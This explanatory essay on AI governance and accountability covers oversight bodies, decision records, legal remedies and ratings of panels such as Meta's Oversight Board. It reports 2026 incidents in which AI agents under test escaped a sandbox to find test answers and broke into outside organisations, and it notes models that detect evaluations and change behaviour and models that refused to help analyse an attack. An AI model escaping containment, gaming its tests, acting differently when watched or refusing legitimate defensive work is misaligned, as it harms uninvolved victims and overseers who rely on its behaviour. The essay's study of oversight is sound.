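The United States does not want outside limits on AI. In February, its representative told the General Assembly that the country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel anyway. At the Security Council in September, the United States again rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation.

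China has given up little so far by supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, because neither can restrict a Chinese laboratory. Komaitis found both China and the United States reluctant to make collective commitments in Geneva. The UN cannot legally override them, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states and either country can veto binding orders from the Security Council. A binding limit therefore needs both governments' consent, which would be easier to get if the limit applied equally to both and each could check the other's compliance.

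More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on Washington to back an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang. Until the two governments agree to one, other countries can act in smaller groups. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Baerbock urged them to do so on protecting children from AI, without waiting for all 193 states.

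Countries without frontier laboratories could bargain as a group over access to their markets, as the EU can with its power to restrict models. African governments, for instance, might jointly require 60 days' notice before anyone sold an AI hacking agent in their countries, and free use of the agent during that time to find flaws in hospital systems. A laboratory might agree, since the repairs would cost it little and could prevent a scandal. But a laboratory that earned only 1% of its revenue in Africa could also refuse and leave, and criminals could still attack African hospitals with a copy they had bought elsewhere.

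Citizens' assemblies can also prepare a country for AI releases it cannot stop. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies should set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. A Kenyan assembly could decide, before any cyberattack, when officials may disconnect a hospital from the internet and which patients' treatment must continue.

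Other countries could also pay for the clinic's repairs without anyone's permission. Baerbock described a proposed UN fund for AI that is meant to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and could cover this kind of work. In July, it was too early to say how much money the fund would have.

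## Making decision-makers answer to those they affect

Suppose nobody pays for the repairs, the laboratory sells the hacking agent, and a customer uses it to break into the clinic's server in Nairobi. The nurses work without patient records for a week, and one patient reacts badly to a drug that the nurses would have known to avoid if they had the records. The clinic's owner wants to know who approved the sale, whether anyone had warned them about clinics like hers, and who will pay for the damage.

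The owner can get answers only if five conditions are met. Someone must have written down the decision and the reasons for it before the sale, since people tend to remember their doubts differently after a disaster. The record must name the person responsible. A court, regulator or other forum must be able to question that person, and to impose a consequence if the reasons were bad. These conditions roughly match Bovens's definition of accountability. She also needs a remedy, because fining the laboratory would not replace her server or treat her patient.

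### Three questions for a laboratory

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a way to start on this without waiting for a law. They focus less on whether anyone could switch off a model than on who would decide to do it. They define people as having control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit it in time to change the outcome, and if they will have to answer for failing to do so. By this definition, an evaluator who can only publish a warning does not have control.

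They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation can refuse, and who is answerable for an approval?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to check?

An answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a power to stop decisions that the organisation has used or has tested in front of an outside observer. "We have robust safety processes" includes none of these. A laboratory could instead name the executive who has approved releases since 1 March, report that critics challenged 12 of 40 decisions and changed three, and admit that nobody has yet tested the power to stop one. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept that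 admission. They consider the number of changed decisions more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either alert supervisors or bad decisions earlier on.

A laboratory could publish its answers next week without anyone's agreement and without revealing anything about how its models work. Contracts and laws would come later. The paper lists 50 older ways of refusing or checking a decision, from the veto of the Roman tribunes to the cord any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line, and finds that almost all began as a single rule. It offers them as illustrations rather than evidence. It also concedes that if customers and investors ignore the answers, the first laboratory to publish will get nothing in return.

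### A record written before the sale

The main internal measure is a decision record, which the laboratory completes before it acts and updates afterwards. For the hacking agent it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence, and who supplied it | The security team expects serious attacks on about 20 of 10,000 clinics |
| Challenge | A critic asks for a six-month delay so that clinics can make repairs |
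| Decision, and who made it | A named executive rejects the delay and gives reasons |
| Can anyone stop or undo it? | The laboratory can end customers' access within an hour, but cannot recover stolen records |
| What happened | Added later: 31 clinics suffered serious attacks |

Judging by the last entry, the security team probably underestimated the danger. If its estimate of 20 was right and the attacks were independent, 31 or more would happen only about once in 75 times. A forum could ask whether the team had good reasons for its estimate at the time.

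Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by how the executive made it, including whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing. A reasonable decision can turn out badly, and punishing people for every bad outcome teaches them to avoid hard cases, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary without the critics' names, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

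The records would also cover decisions other than releases. OpenAI's staff were not deploying anything when they let a test continue on 27 June despite an alert, but that decision still mattered to Hugging Face. Under the paper's proposal, each AI agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date.

The clinic's lawyer could use the record's entry about 20 clinics to show that the laboratory foresaw the harm, so company lawyers may advise executives to write down as little as possible. A law that required records and treated a missing one as evidence against the company would make that advice less attractive.

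The paper concedes that a record by itself only provides an explanation. If it cannot lead to a correction, a repair or a sanction, "the name is decoration". The proposal also offers few remedies for people outside the laboratory. It suggests that an independent body judge the answers, with five to seven members drawn from AI safety research, a field such as public health, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI. A hospital that had bought an AI system might supply a member, but the clinic, which has bought nothing, would have no seat. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they have an interest in the idea's success.

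### A supervisor who can stop a test

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning embedded evaluators into supervisors with independent funding and the right to halt any action on a short, published list: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents work outside a sandbox, the isolated environment in which companies test them. All participating laboratories would pay into one fund, so none would pay its own supervisor. A laboratory also could not dismiss its supervisor. Concerns would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an outside body, with a deadline at each stage.

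Such a supervisor might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in. But the supervisor would have had to understand the alert, which OpenAI's own staff did not. Better software would help. When OpenAI replayed the events through its new monitors in October, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours before it happened, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. That is enough time to stop a test if someone on duty has the authority to do it.

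Supervisors also have to be willing to use their powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller steps, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. To guard against this, the paper proposes requiring AI supervisors to record their decisions not to act.

A contract could create the post quickly, but Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that contracts are least binding in the cases that matter most, since a laboratory facing an expensive halt could withdraw or move the work abroad. They expect lasting oversight to require a statute, and in the meantime they want investors, insurers and cloud providers to insist on supervision.

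### Time to build and time to check

For every new generation of models, each laboratory would also publish the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access needs to finish a review that the team defined in advance.

Suppose a laboratory builds a new model every 60 days and one team takes 90 days to review each. The team finishes reviewing the first model on day 150, when the laboratory has already built a second. By the time it finishes reviewing the fourth, on day 420, that model has been ready for 180 days and the laboratory is completing its seventh. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this growing backlog of unanswered questions "review debt". If a laboratory said in advance which questions it had to settle before taking the next step, everyone could see whether it had kept to that rule.

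The two figures do not measure safety, because a review's length does not show how good it was. Companies could also manipulate them, for instance by recording a late start to building, so the supervisor would keep the original logs. But delays in understanding matter. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until July.

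### When Hugging Face and three others found out

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of organisations uninvolved in the tests. The OpenAI agents had escaped a sandbox and were looking for the answers to their test. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran some of its tests, had left an internet connection open, and the models mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

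| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the break-ins happened | 11 to 13 July, at Hugging Face | From April, at three organisations |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July |
| When the laboratory told those harmed | 20 July | 27 July, though it had not reached one of them by 30 July |
| When the laboratory told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| Outsiders who helped to investigate | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | Irregular, with a METR review under discussion |
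| Help the laboratory offered | Joint investigation and access to models for defence | Work on repairs |

Hugging Face could protect itself. It detected the intrusion, announced it and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026). *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (BTPM, 2026) reports that the company had some trouble because Anthropic's models refused to help analyse the attack, and it had to use a Chinese model instead.

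The clinic would probably have noticed nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that neither of the two victims the company reached had noticed anything. At least 88 days passed between the earliest incident and the first attempt to tell those affected. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and it later found a fourth case. In Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, former Pentagon official Gregory Allen said that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was.

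Other affected people may have learned even less. In one incident, a harmful program that Claude had put on a public website ran on 15 systems, one of them a security company's. Anthropic told that company and the website's operators, but did not say whether anyone had told the owners of the other 14. In another incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. If those rows described patients, the patients would depend on the organisation to tell them. Anthropic has not named the organisations, which spares them embarrassment and perhaps further attacks, but makes it hard for their customers to ask questions.

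OpenAI's agents also used strangers' accounts on four other services, and OpenAI (2026) promised to notify the services' owners. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identified one affected party as a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

The laboratories chose the first investigators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved, and CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked what the agents had done to other networks. The Foundation's safety committee oversaw the review. OpenAI admits in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This is much more explanation than most companies give, but none of the five actions OpenAI announced in July was a payment to anyone harmed.

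### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, the clinic's owner could complain to a national market surveillance authority, as can any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach, even if they live outside the EU. The Act does not promise a ruling or compensation. But only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Act expressly gives companies that build their own products on a model the right to complain to the Commission about breaches of those rules, while a letter from the clinic would only be a tip.

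The Act also entitles people to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system to make certain important decisions about them. A patient in Lyon might use this right if a system helped deny her a public benefit. The right would not help the patients in Nairobi, because the hacking agent made no such decision about them.

Whether the Act covers testing is still in dispute. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the rules do not apply during tests but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even on that reading, the law might not cover an agent that escaped and attacked only a clinic in Kenya. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked both companies whether the hacks had affected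 organisations in the EU. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It had imposed no penalty by early December, and any fine would go to the EU rather than to the victims.

### Suing the laboratory

Tort law lets people sue those who wrongfully harm them, even without a contract. In a negligence case, the clinic would have to prove that the laboratory owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the damage. Causation is fairly easy to prove if the laboratory's own agent breaks in during a test. If a criminal bought the agent, the laboratory would blame the criminal, and the clinic would have to show that the laboratory should have foreseen the crime.

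American courts also often refuse negligence claims from strangers who have lost only money, so the injured patient would have a stronger case than the owner who lost a week's income. The main federal anti-hacking law lets some victims sue, but it concerns intentional access, and whether a company intends what its agent does against instructions is unclear. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would remove some of this doubt.

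A new EU product liability directive makes some claims easier. It covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. It could help an injured patient in the EU, but not a clinic that had lost its records. It probably would not cover an internal test model either, and Kenyan law would normally govern harm in Nairobi. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

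Cost may stop a case before any of these questions arise. If each of the 31 attacked clinics lost $20,000, their claims would total $620,000, which is little to recover from a long lawsuit in San Francisco against a company with billions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary security company that made mistakes like Anthropic's could face lawsuits and regulators. But an organisation can sue only if it knows it has a claim.

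A government can sue without showing that it was a victim. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance and an unfair business practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state alleges at least 80 incidents, some involving government databases of sensitive health information. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replies that it has been open about the problem and has strengthened its safeguards. It also says the state seems to be singling it out over something every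 major laboratory has found.

Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could protect the clinic from the next attack, but the profits would not automatically go to anyone the agents had harmed. A private person can generally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from the general public's. Hugging Face might well qualify, and so might the clinic if an escaped agent had attacked it.

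Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier to make them pause development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. The nonprofits are asking a court to make a decision that Congress has so far declined to make, and judges may be reluctant to do so.

### Reports that go to the state

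Since January 2026, a Californian law has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers. An agent that copied the clinic's records without hurting anyone might not qualify. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

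The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them about the summer's incidents before the public knew. Neither law requires a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agent entered its systems.

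Ordinary data protection law makes the victim of a breach report it. In Kenya, the clinic would have to notify the national regulator within 72 hours of learning of a serious data breach, and would have to tell its patients too. Legislators could set the same deadline for a laboratory that finds its agent has entered someone else's system. This would demand little of laboratories, and the three organisations in Anthropic's case would have heard at about the same time as they did. To shorten the wait since April, the law would also have to require laboratories to check their tests promptly.

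### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and let people complain to a competent authority. The treaty generally excludes research and development but covers tests that could interfere with human rights. That approach would suit the 2026 incidents better than exempting anything not yet on the market.

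The treaty's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country can choose how to deal with other private companies, as long as it addresses the risks they create. The treaty does not bind the United States, which signed but has not ratified it, or Kenya, which has not signed. People cannot bring a case under the treaty to an international court, so they have to rely on whatever remedy their own government creates. A conference of the member countries reviews how the treaty is working.

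### Challenging a decision from outside

All these routes depend on outsiders being able to challenge a decision that nobody asked them about. Cohen and Suzor, in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Internet Policy Review, 2024), call this public contestability. They argue that it must accompany the forums and consultations that companies run, because a company can keep awkward subjects off the agenda and may treat the resulting agreement as if it included people who were never there. The prospect of a challenge also gives executives a reason to listen earlier.

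In their account, contestability requires that people can organise, that power is divided, and that some information is outside the company's control. The 2026 incidents met these conditions poorly. Anthropic's victims could not easily find one another because nobody had published their names, though a regulator could have put them in touch privately. Both laboratories decided which outsiders would investigate and what they could see, though California has since begun an inquiry that OpenAI does not control.

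Cohen and Suzor do not want every protest to go through an official channel. They cite activists in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. But without regular channels, each group has to spend its own time and money to be heard, and a group such as a clinic with a damaged server has little of either.

### People who act for those who cannot

The clinic may therefore have to depend on somebody else. In *Accountability in an Unequal World* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein called this surrogate accountability. A third party stands in for people who ought to be able to hold a powerful actor to account but lack the means to punish it. The surrogate can set the standards, check whether the powerful actor met them, or impose a sanction.

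After the Hugging Face attack, surrogates were most effective at uncovering information. METR's report, published in late August, revealed the scale of the incident and shook some people inside the industry. Days later, Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October, and pointed out that the company had not mentioned the warnings in its reply to an earlier letter. As members of the minority, they could not issue a subpoena, but they may be able to from January, when their party takes control of the House.

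Surrogates inside a company are in a weaker position because the company can dismiss them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had argued for an industry agreement to keep models' written reasoning visible to people, and Wang had signed a petition to slow AI development.

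OpenAI says it was investigating a suspected leak about the design of its Astra model and found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the messaging app Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

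The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had permission to speak to the outside researcher the company suspected of the leak, and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang was given a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, she said in a statement that she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.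 OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company is entitled to protect trade secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing what it found. But the vagueness does some harm even if the dismissals were justified. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, but that fear would be natural, since employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired. Employees also have more to lose than other surrogates, and outside evaluators often rely on them to learn what to look for.

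OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which were to admit outside safety auditors, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. The researchers also asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, and it is easier to check whether the company does this. Anthropic did something like this in October, when it gave METR staff employee-like access and told its own employees to share information with them, except for a few categories such as the design of its models.

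The law protects only some of these conversations. California forbids frontier laboratories from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. Extending it to approved evaluators would protect an employee in Korbak's position who reported such a danger to them, but not an employee who leaked trade secrets unrelated to safety.

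Surrogates also choose their own priorities. The clinic did not appoint METR or the three researchers, and it cannot replace them if they neglect its interests. After an attack, it would probably want prompt notice and money for a new server, but the researchers' recommendations to OpenAI included neither.

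## Judging whether a body gives affected people real power

Suppose that after the attack the laboratory announces a panel to represent the people its models affect, and offers the clinic's owner a place on it. If the panel turns out to have no power, her name will have helped the laboratory look accountable. Before she accepts, she needs to find out whether the panel could change a decision. Two published scales can help, although neither was designed for someone in her position.

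### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses levels to rate how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly. The idea comes partly from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, which describe how much responsibility has passed from the driver to the car. The last column of the table applies the paper's levels to the hacking agent.

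| Level | What it requires | The hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | The chief executive approves the sale |
| L1 | The company asks for input when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets the answer | The laboratory consults 200 people, then does what it thinks best |
| L2 | The process produces a finished decision, which stands unless the company changes or vetoes it in a way fixed in advance | An assembly orders a six-month delay, which the board can reject only on published grounds |
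| L3 | The company cannot veto a decision that is feasible and within the agreed remit | The delay stands |
| L4 | Certain events automatically start a binding process | Every model that can break into hospital servers goes to an assembly before sale |
| L5 | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to hold such processes | The assembly extends the rule to internal tests |

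A company can be at different levels for different decisions, so a level means little unless the decision is specified. For example, a laboratory could give a panel L5 power over a chatbot's tone while keeping every release decision at L0.

Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the highest level for everything, because a binding vote by badly informed people can do harm. They add 13 measures of whether a process is good enough for the power it has, including whether its members are representative, the company has legally bound itself to the result, and outside watchdogs check what happens afterwards.

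Assigning a level is mostly a matter of fact, since the company either has a veto or doesn't, but L3 depends on who decides that a decision is not feasible. The 13 measures leave much more to judgement because they are "to what extent" questions with no pass mark, and whoever answers them then decides how much power the process deserves. Several of the framework's creators also work for organisations that promote or run such processes, and two worked at Meta, whose bodies the paper rates, though it puts Meta's Community Forums at only L1.

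Anthropic's consultation on Claude's constitution was arguably at L1 too. It could have reached L2 if the company had committed in advance to a procedure for editing, accepting or rejecting the public's principles. That would have required very little of Anthropic, and outsiders could have checked whether it followed the procedure.

### One researcher's 36 ratings

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) judges whole arrangements for governing AI rather than single decisions. Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, drew six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory and turned each into a question. The possible ratings are strong, adequate, strained and failing.

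Rost applied the questions to six arrangements: sentencing software in American courts, American regulation of AI medical devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections as a model for AI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. The table compares the voluntary commitments with the best rating any of the six received.

| Dimension | Question, in brief | Voluntary commitments | Best of the six |
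|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people bound by decisions reasonably accept the reasons for them? | Failing | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strained | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Failing | Adequate |
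| Subsidiarity | Is authority at the lowest level that can use it well? | Strained | Strong |
| Institutional resilience | Would oversight survive if one part of it failed? | Failing | Adequate |

The commitments fail on four dimensions, mainly because the laboratories write them, choose the tests and judge the results. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, some outsiders thought the changes weakened it, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose consequences. People affected by a release had no effective way to contest it.

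These ratings are the judgement of one person, Rost, who devised the framework and scored all 36 combinations using published evidence and written criteria for each rating. Rost lists three ratings as borderline and accepts that a reviewer could reasonably mark the commitments as failing on corrigibility too. The six cases also can't show whether oversight of the laboratories is weak because their models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. Rost presents the results as hypotheses for independent raters to test.

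The accountability rating would probably stay the same if it were updated. METR's access to Anthropic since October gives outsiders more information, but METR cannot impose a consequence, and under Rost's criteria missing one condition is enough to fail. The US government did impose a consequence on Anthropic in June, but through export controls rather than anything the company had promised.

None of the six arrangements rated better than adequate on non-domination. Even the American medical regulator, which can recall a product and rates strong on corrigibility, leaves patients unable to contest the reasoning behind an AI diagnosis. A body can have the power to stop a product while giving little power to the people the product affects, so a test has to cover both.

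### Google's nine-day council

Companies have already created bodies to guide or judge them, and the history of those bodies shows what to look for. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member of the company's council, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. On 4 April Google disbanded the council, which had never met.

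People disagreed about whether James belonged on Google's advisory council. Some thought an advisory body needed conservatives, while the petitioners thought a member should not oppose the rights of people whom AI might harm. Google had chosen the members without an open process that could have settled the disagreement, and it could end the council as easily as it had created it. Fixed terms would have protected the members, but they would also have kept someone whom some affected people distrusted. Letting affected groups nominate members would have dealt with both problems better.

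### Meta's Oversight Board after five years

The Oversight Board has lasted much longer. Meta, then called Facebook, announced in 2018 that it would create the Board to review decisions about which posts stay on its platforms, and the Board took its first cases in 2020. Its 21 members can overrule the company on a particular post. They can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and the company has 60 days to respond.

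According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (2025), Meta has kept its promises to follow the Board's rulings and respond publicly to the recommendations. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* (2025) counts more than 200 published decisions and 317 recommendations. The Board says Meta has implemented 75% of the recommendations. That may be generous, because a similar figure of 74% in the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* includes recommendations still in progress and work Meta said it was already doing.

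Some of the changes clearly mattered to users. Since 2024, Meta has told people which rule it thinks their post broke. Meta also allowed an Iranian protest slogan against the country's supreme leader after the Board objected to its removal. Instagram posts using the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts, though the protests may explain part of the increase.

The Board had much less influence over Meta's most important decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and allow some kinds of hateful speech that it had banned. Platformer reports that the announcement surprised the Board, which responded with a statement welcoming the new approach to fact-checking. In November Meta asked the Board for advice on introducing Community Notes, the replacement for fact-checking, in other countries.

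By then, ten months had passed since the announcement. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the advice the Board published in March. The Board gave criteria for delaying the programme or leaving out a country, such as an armed conflict or a coming election, but did not tell Meta to halt the expansion. It also doubted that Community Notes could do the main job Meta intended for it. That doubt would have been more useful before Meta decided to end fact-checking in the United States.

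Ovadya and colleagues rate the Board L4 for individual posts and L1 for policy, and note that Meta did not design it to be democratically representative. An AI laboratory could easily copy this division of power, for example by letting a panel make the final decision on whether a chatbot should have refused a particular user while giving it no say in whether the laboratory sells a hacking agent.

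Money may also make the Board cautious. Meta cannot take back the money it has committed to the Board's trust, but the funding runs only to 2027. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board from its beginnings, told Platformer that this limits the Board's willingness to push back against Meta, partly because some members don't want to lose a well-paid job. Platformer points to the Board's silence in 2025 over reports that Meta's rules had let chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. The Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza gave a different explanation, saying that acting like a court had kept it from commenting outside its cases.

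Klonick gave the Board a C and still thought it worth creating, because campaigners and governments used to have no reliable way to reach Meta. It has probably helped most outside the United States, where the press takes less interest in Meta's mistakes. No other platform has adopted the model, but the Board's scope has grown somewhat. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) describes the Board's first review of how the company disables accounts.

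### Seven questions an outsider can ask

The clinic's owner can ask seven questions based on the two scales and this history. Most of the answers should be in documents that an honest laboratory could show her.

**Who sets the agenda?** She could check whether the panel's written remit lets members raise subjects themselves, and ask for the last ten items the panel discussed and who proposed each one. If the laboratory proposed all ten, and they concern the wording of warnings rather than whether to sell the agent, that suggests the panel can't take up the important decisions. An automatic trigger, as at L4, would be good evidence of independence.

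**Who picks and removes members?** The rules on appointment and dismissal matter more than the members' reputations. If the laboratory can remove members after an awkward vote, they may avoid casting one, and the laboratory may never need to use that power. Who can abolish the whole panel also matters, since Google abolished its panel without having to dismiss anyone individually.

**Which affected groups are absent?** Someone judging the body can compare its members with a list of the groups a release could harm, such as foreign clinics and security testers. She can also check whether a member from one of these groups can consult the rest of the group, and whether the group can replace that member.

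A right to see test results and incident reports gives a panel much more power than a presentation by the laboratory's staff. Dates are also useful evidence, since a laboratory that signed contracts with customers in March and briefed the panel in April consulted it too late. The panel also needs its own experts because, as Rost points out, some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

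**Must anyone follow its decision?** She should look for the clause that makes a decision binding and for any exceptions. If the panel can only advise, someone should at least have to reply in writing by a deadline. She can check a few old recommendations against the replies. Unanswered advice is an obvious sign of failure, and a polite reply that gives no reasons is not much better.

**Who pays for it?** The funding agreement will show when the money runs out and who decides on renewal. A three-year fund that the laboratory can't withdraw protects the members better in the first year than in the third, when renewal is near. A levy on all laboratories would protect them throughout.

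**Which decisions has it changed?** Answering this requires a record of what the laboratory planned before the panel met. The share of recommendations adopted is not enough, because a laboratory that accepted 99 suggestions about its help pages and rejected one to delay the hacking agent would have an adoption rate of 99%. She should ask for the most important decision that came out differently, and what the laboratory gave up to make the change.

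### Four bodies scored

The table applies the questions to two bodies that exist or should soon, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board committees in the White House Accord. It also applies them to Anthropic's completed public consultation on Claude's constitution and Frazier's proposed People's AI Constitution Council. An answer scores 2 if the body has what it needs, 1 if it has part of it, and 0 if it has almost none of it or there is no public evidence.

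| Question | Trust | Accord committees | Consultation | Council (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 1: can raise concerns, but cannot force a vote on a launch | 0: reviews compliance with a document that the companies agreed to | 1: people wrote their own principles, but on Anthropic's question | 1: the public can petition to add constitutions, but releases are off the agenda |
| Members | 1: trustees have no financial interest, but founders helped to choose the first ones | 0: each company designates its own | 1: a cross-section of Americans, recruited by the organisers | 2: chosen by lot for two years |
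| Absent groups | 0: no seat for any affected group | 0: no seat for any affected group | 1: Americans only | 1: Americans only |
| Information | 1: advises on major decisions, and its directors can see more | 1: receives reports from staff and auditors | 0: no inside information | 1: sees how models behave under each constitution |
| Must anyone follow it? | 1: its votes for directors count, but its advice does not bind | 1: is meant to make sure that repairs happen, without legal force | 0: Anthropic chose what to accept | 1: binds federal agencies, but laboratories can give up the contracts |
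| Money | 0: its share pays nothing, so Anthropic probably covers its costs | 0: the company pays | 0: a company exercise | 2: presumably public money |
| Decisions changed | 0: no release publicly known | 0: no review yet | 1: one principle in Claude's constitution | 0: does not exist |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The totals are a poor guide to power. The trust, which has power but includes no affected people, scores 4, the same as the consultation, which included affected people but gave them no power. The rows on absent groups and on whether anyone must follow the decision are a better first check, because a zero in either means that affected people lack real power. Only the proposed Council has no zero in either row, and its power would cover how models behave, not when companies release them. On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, it would be at about L4 for what federal agencies buy and L0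 for releases.

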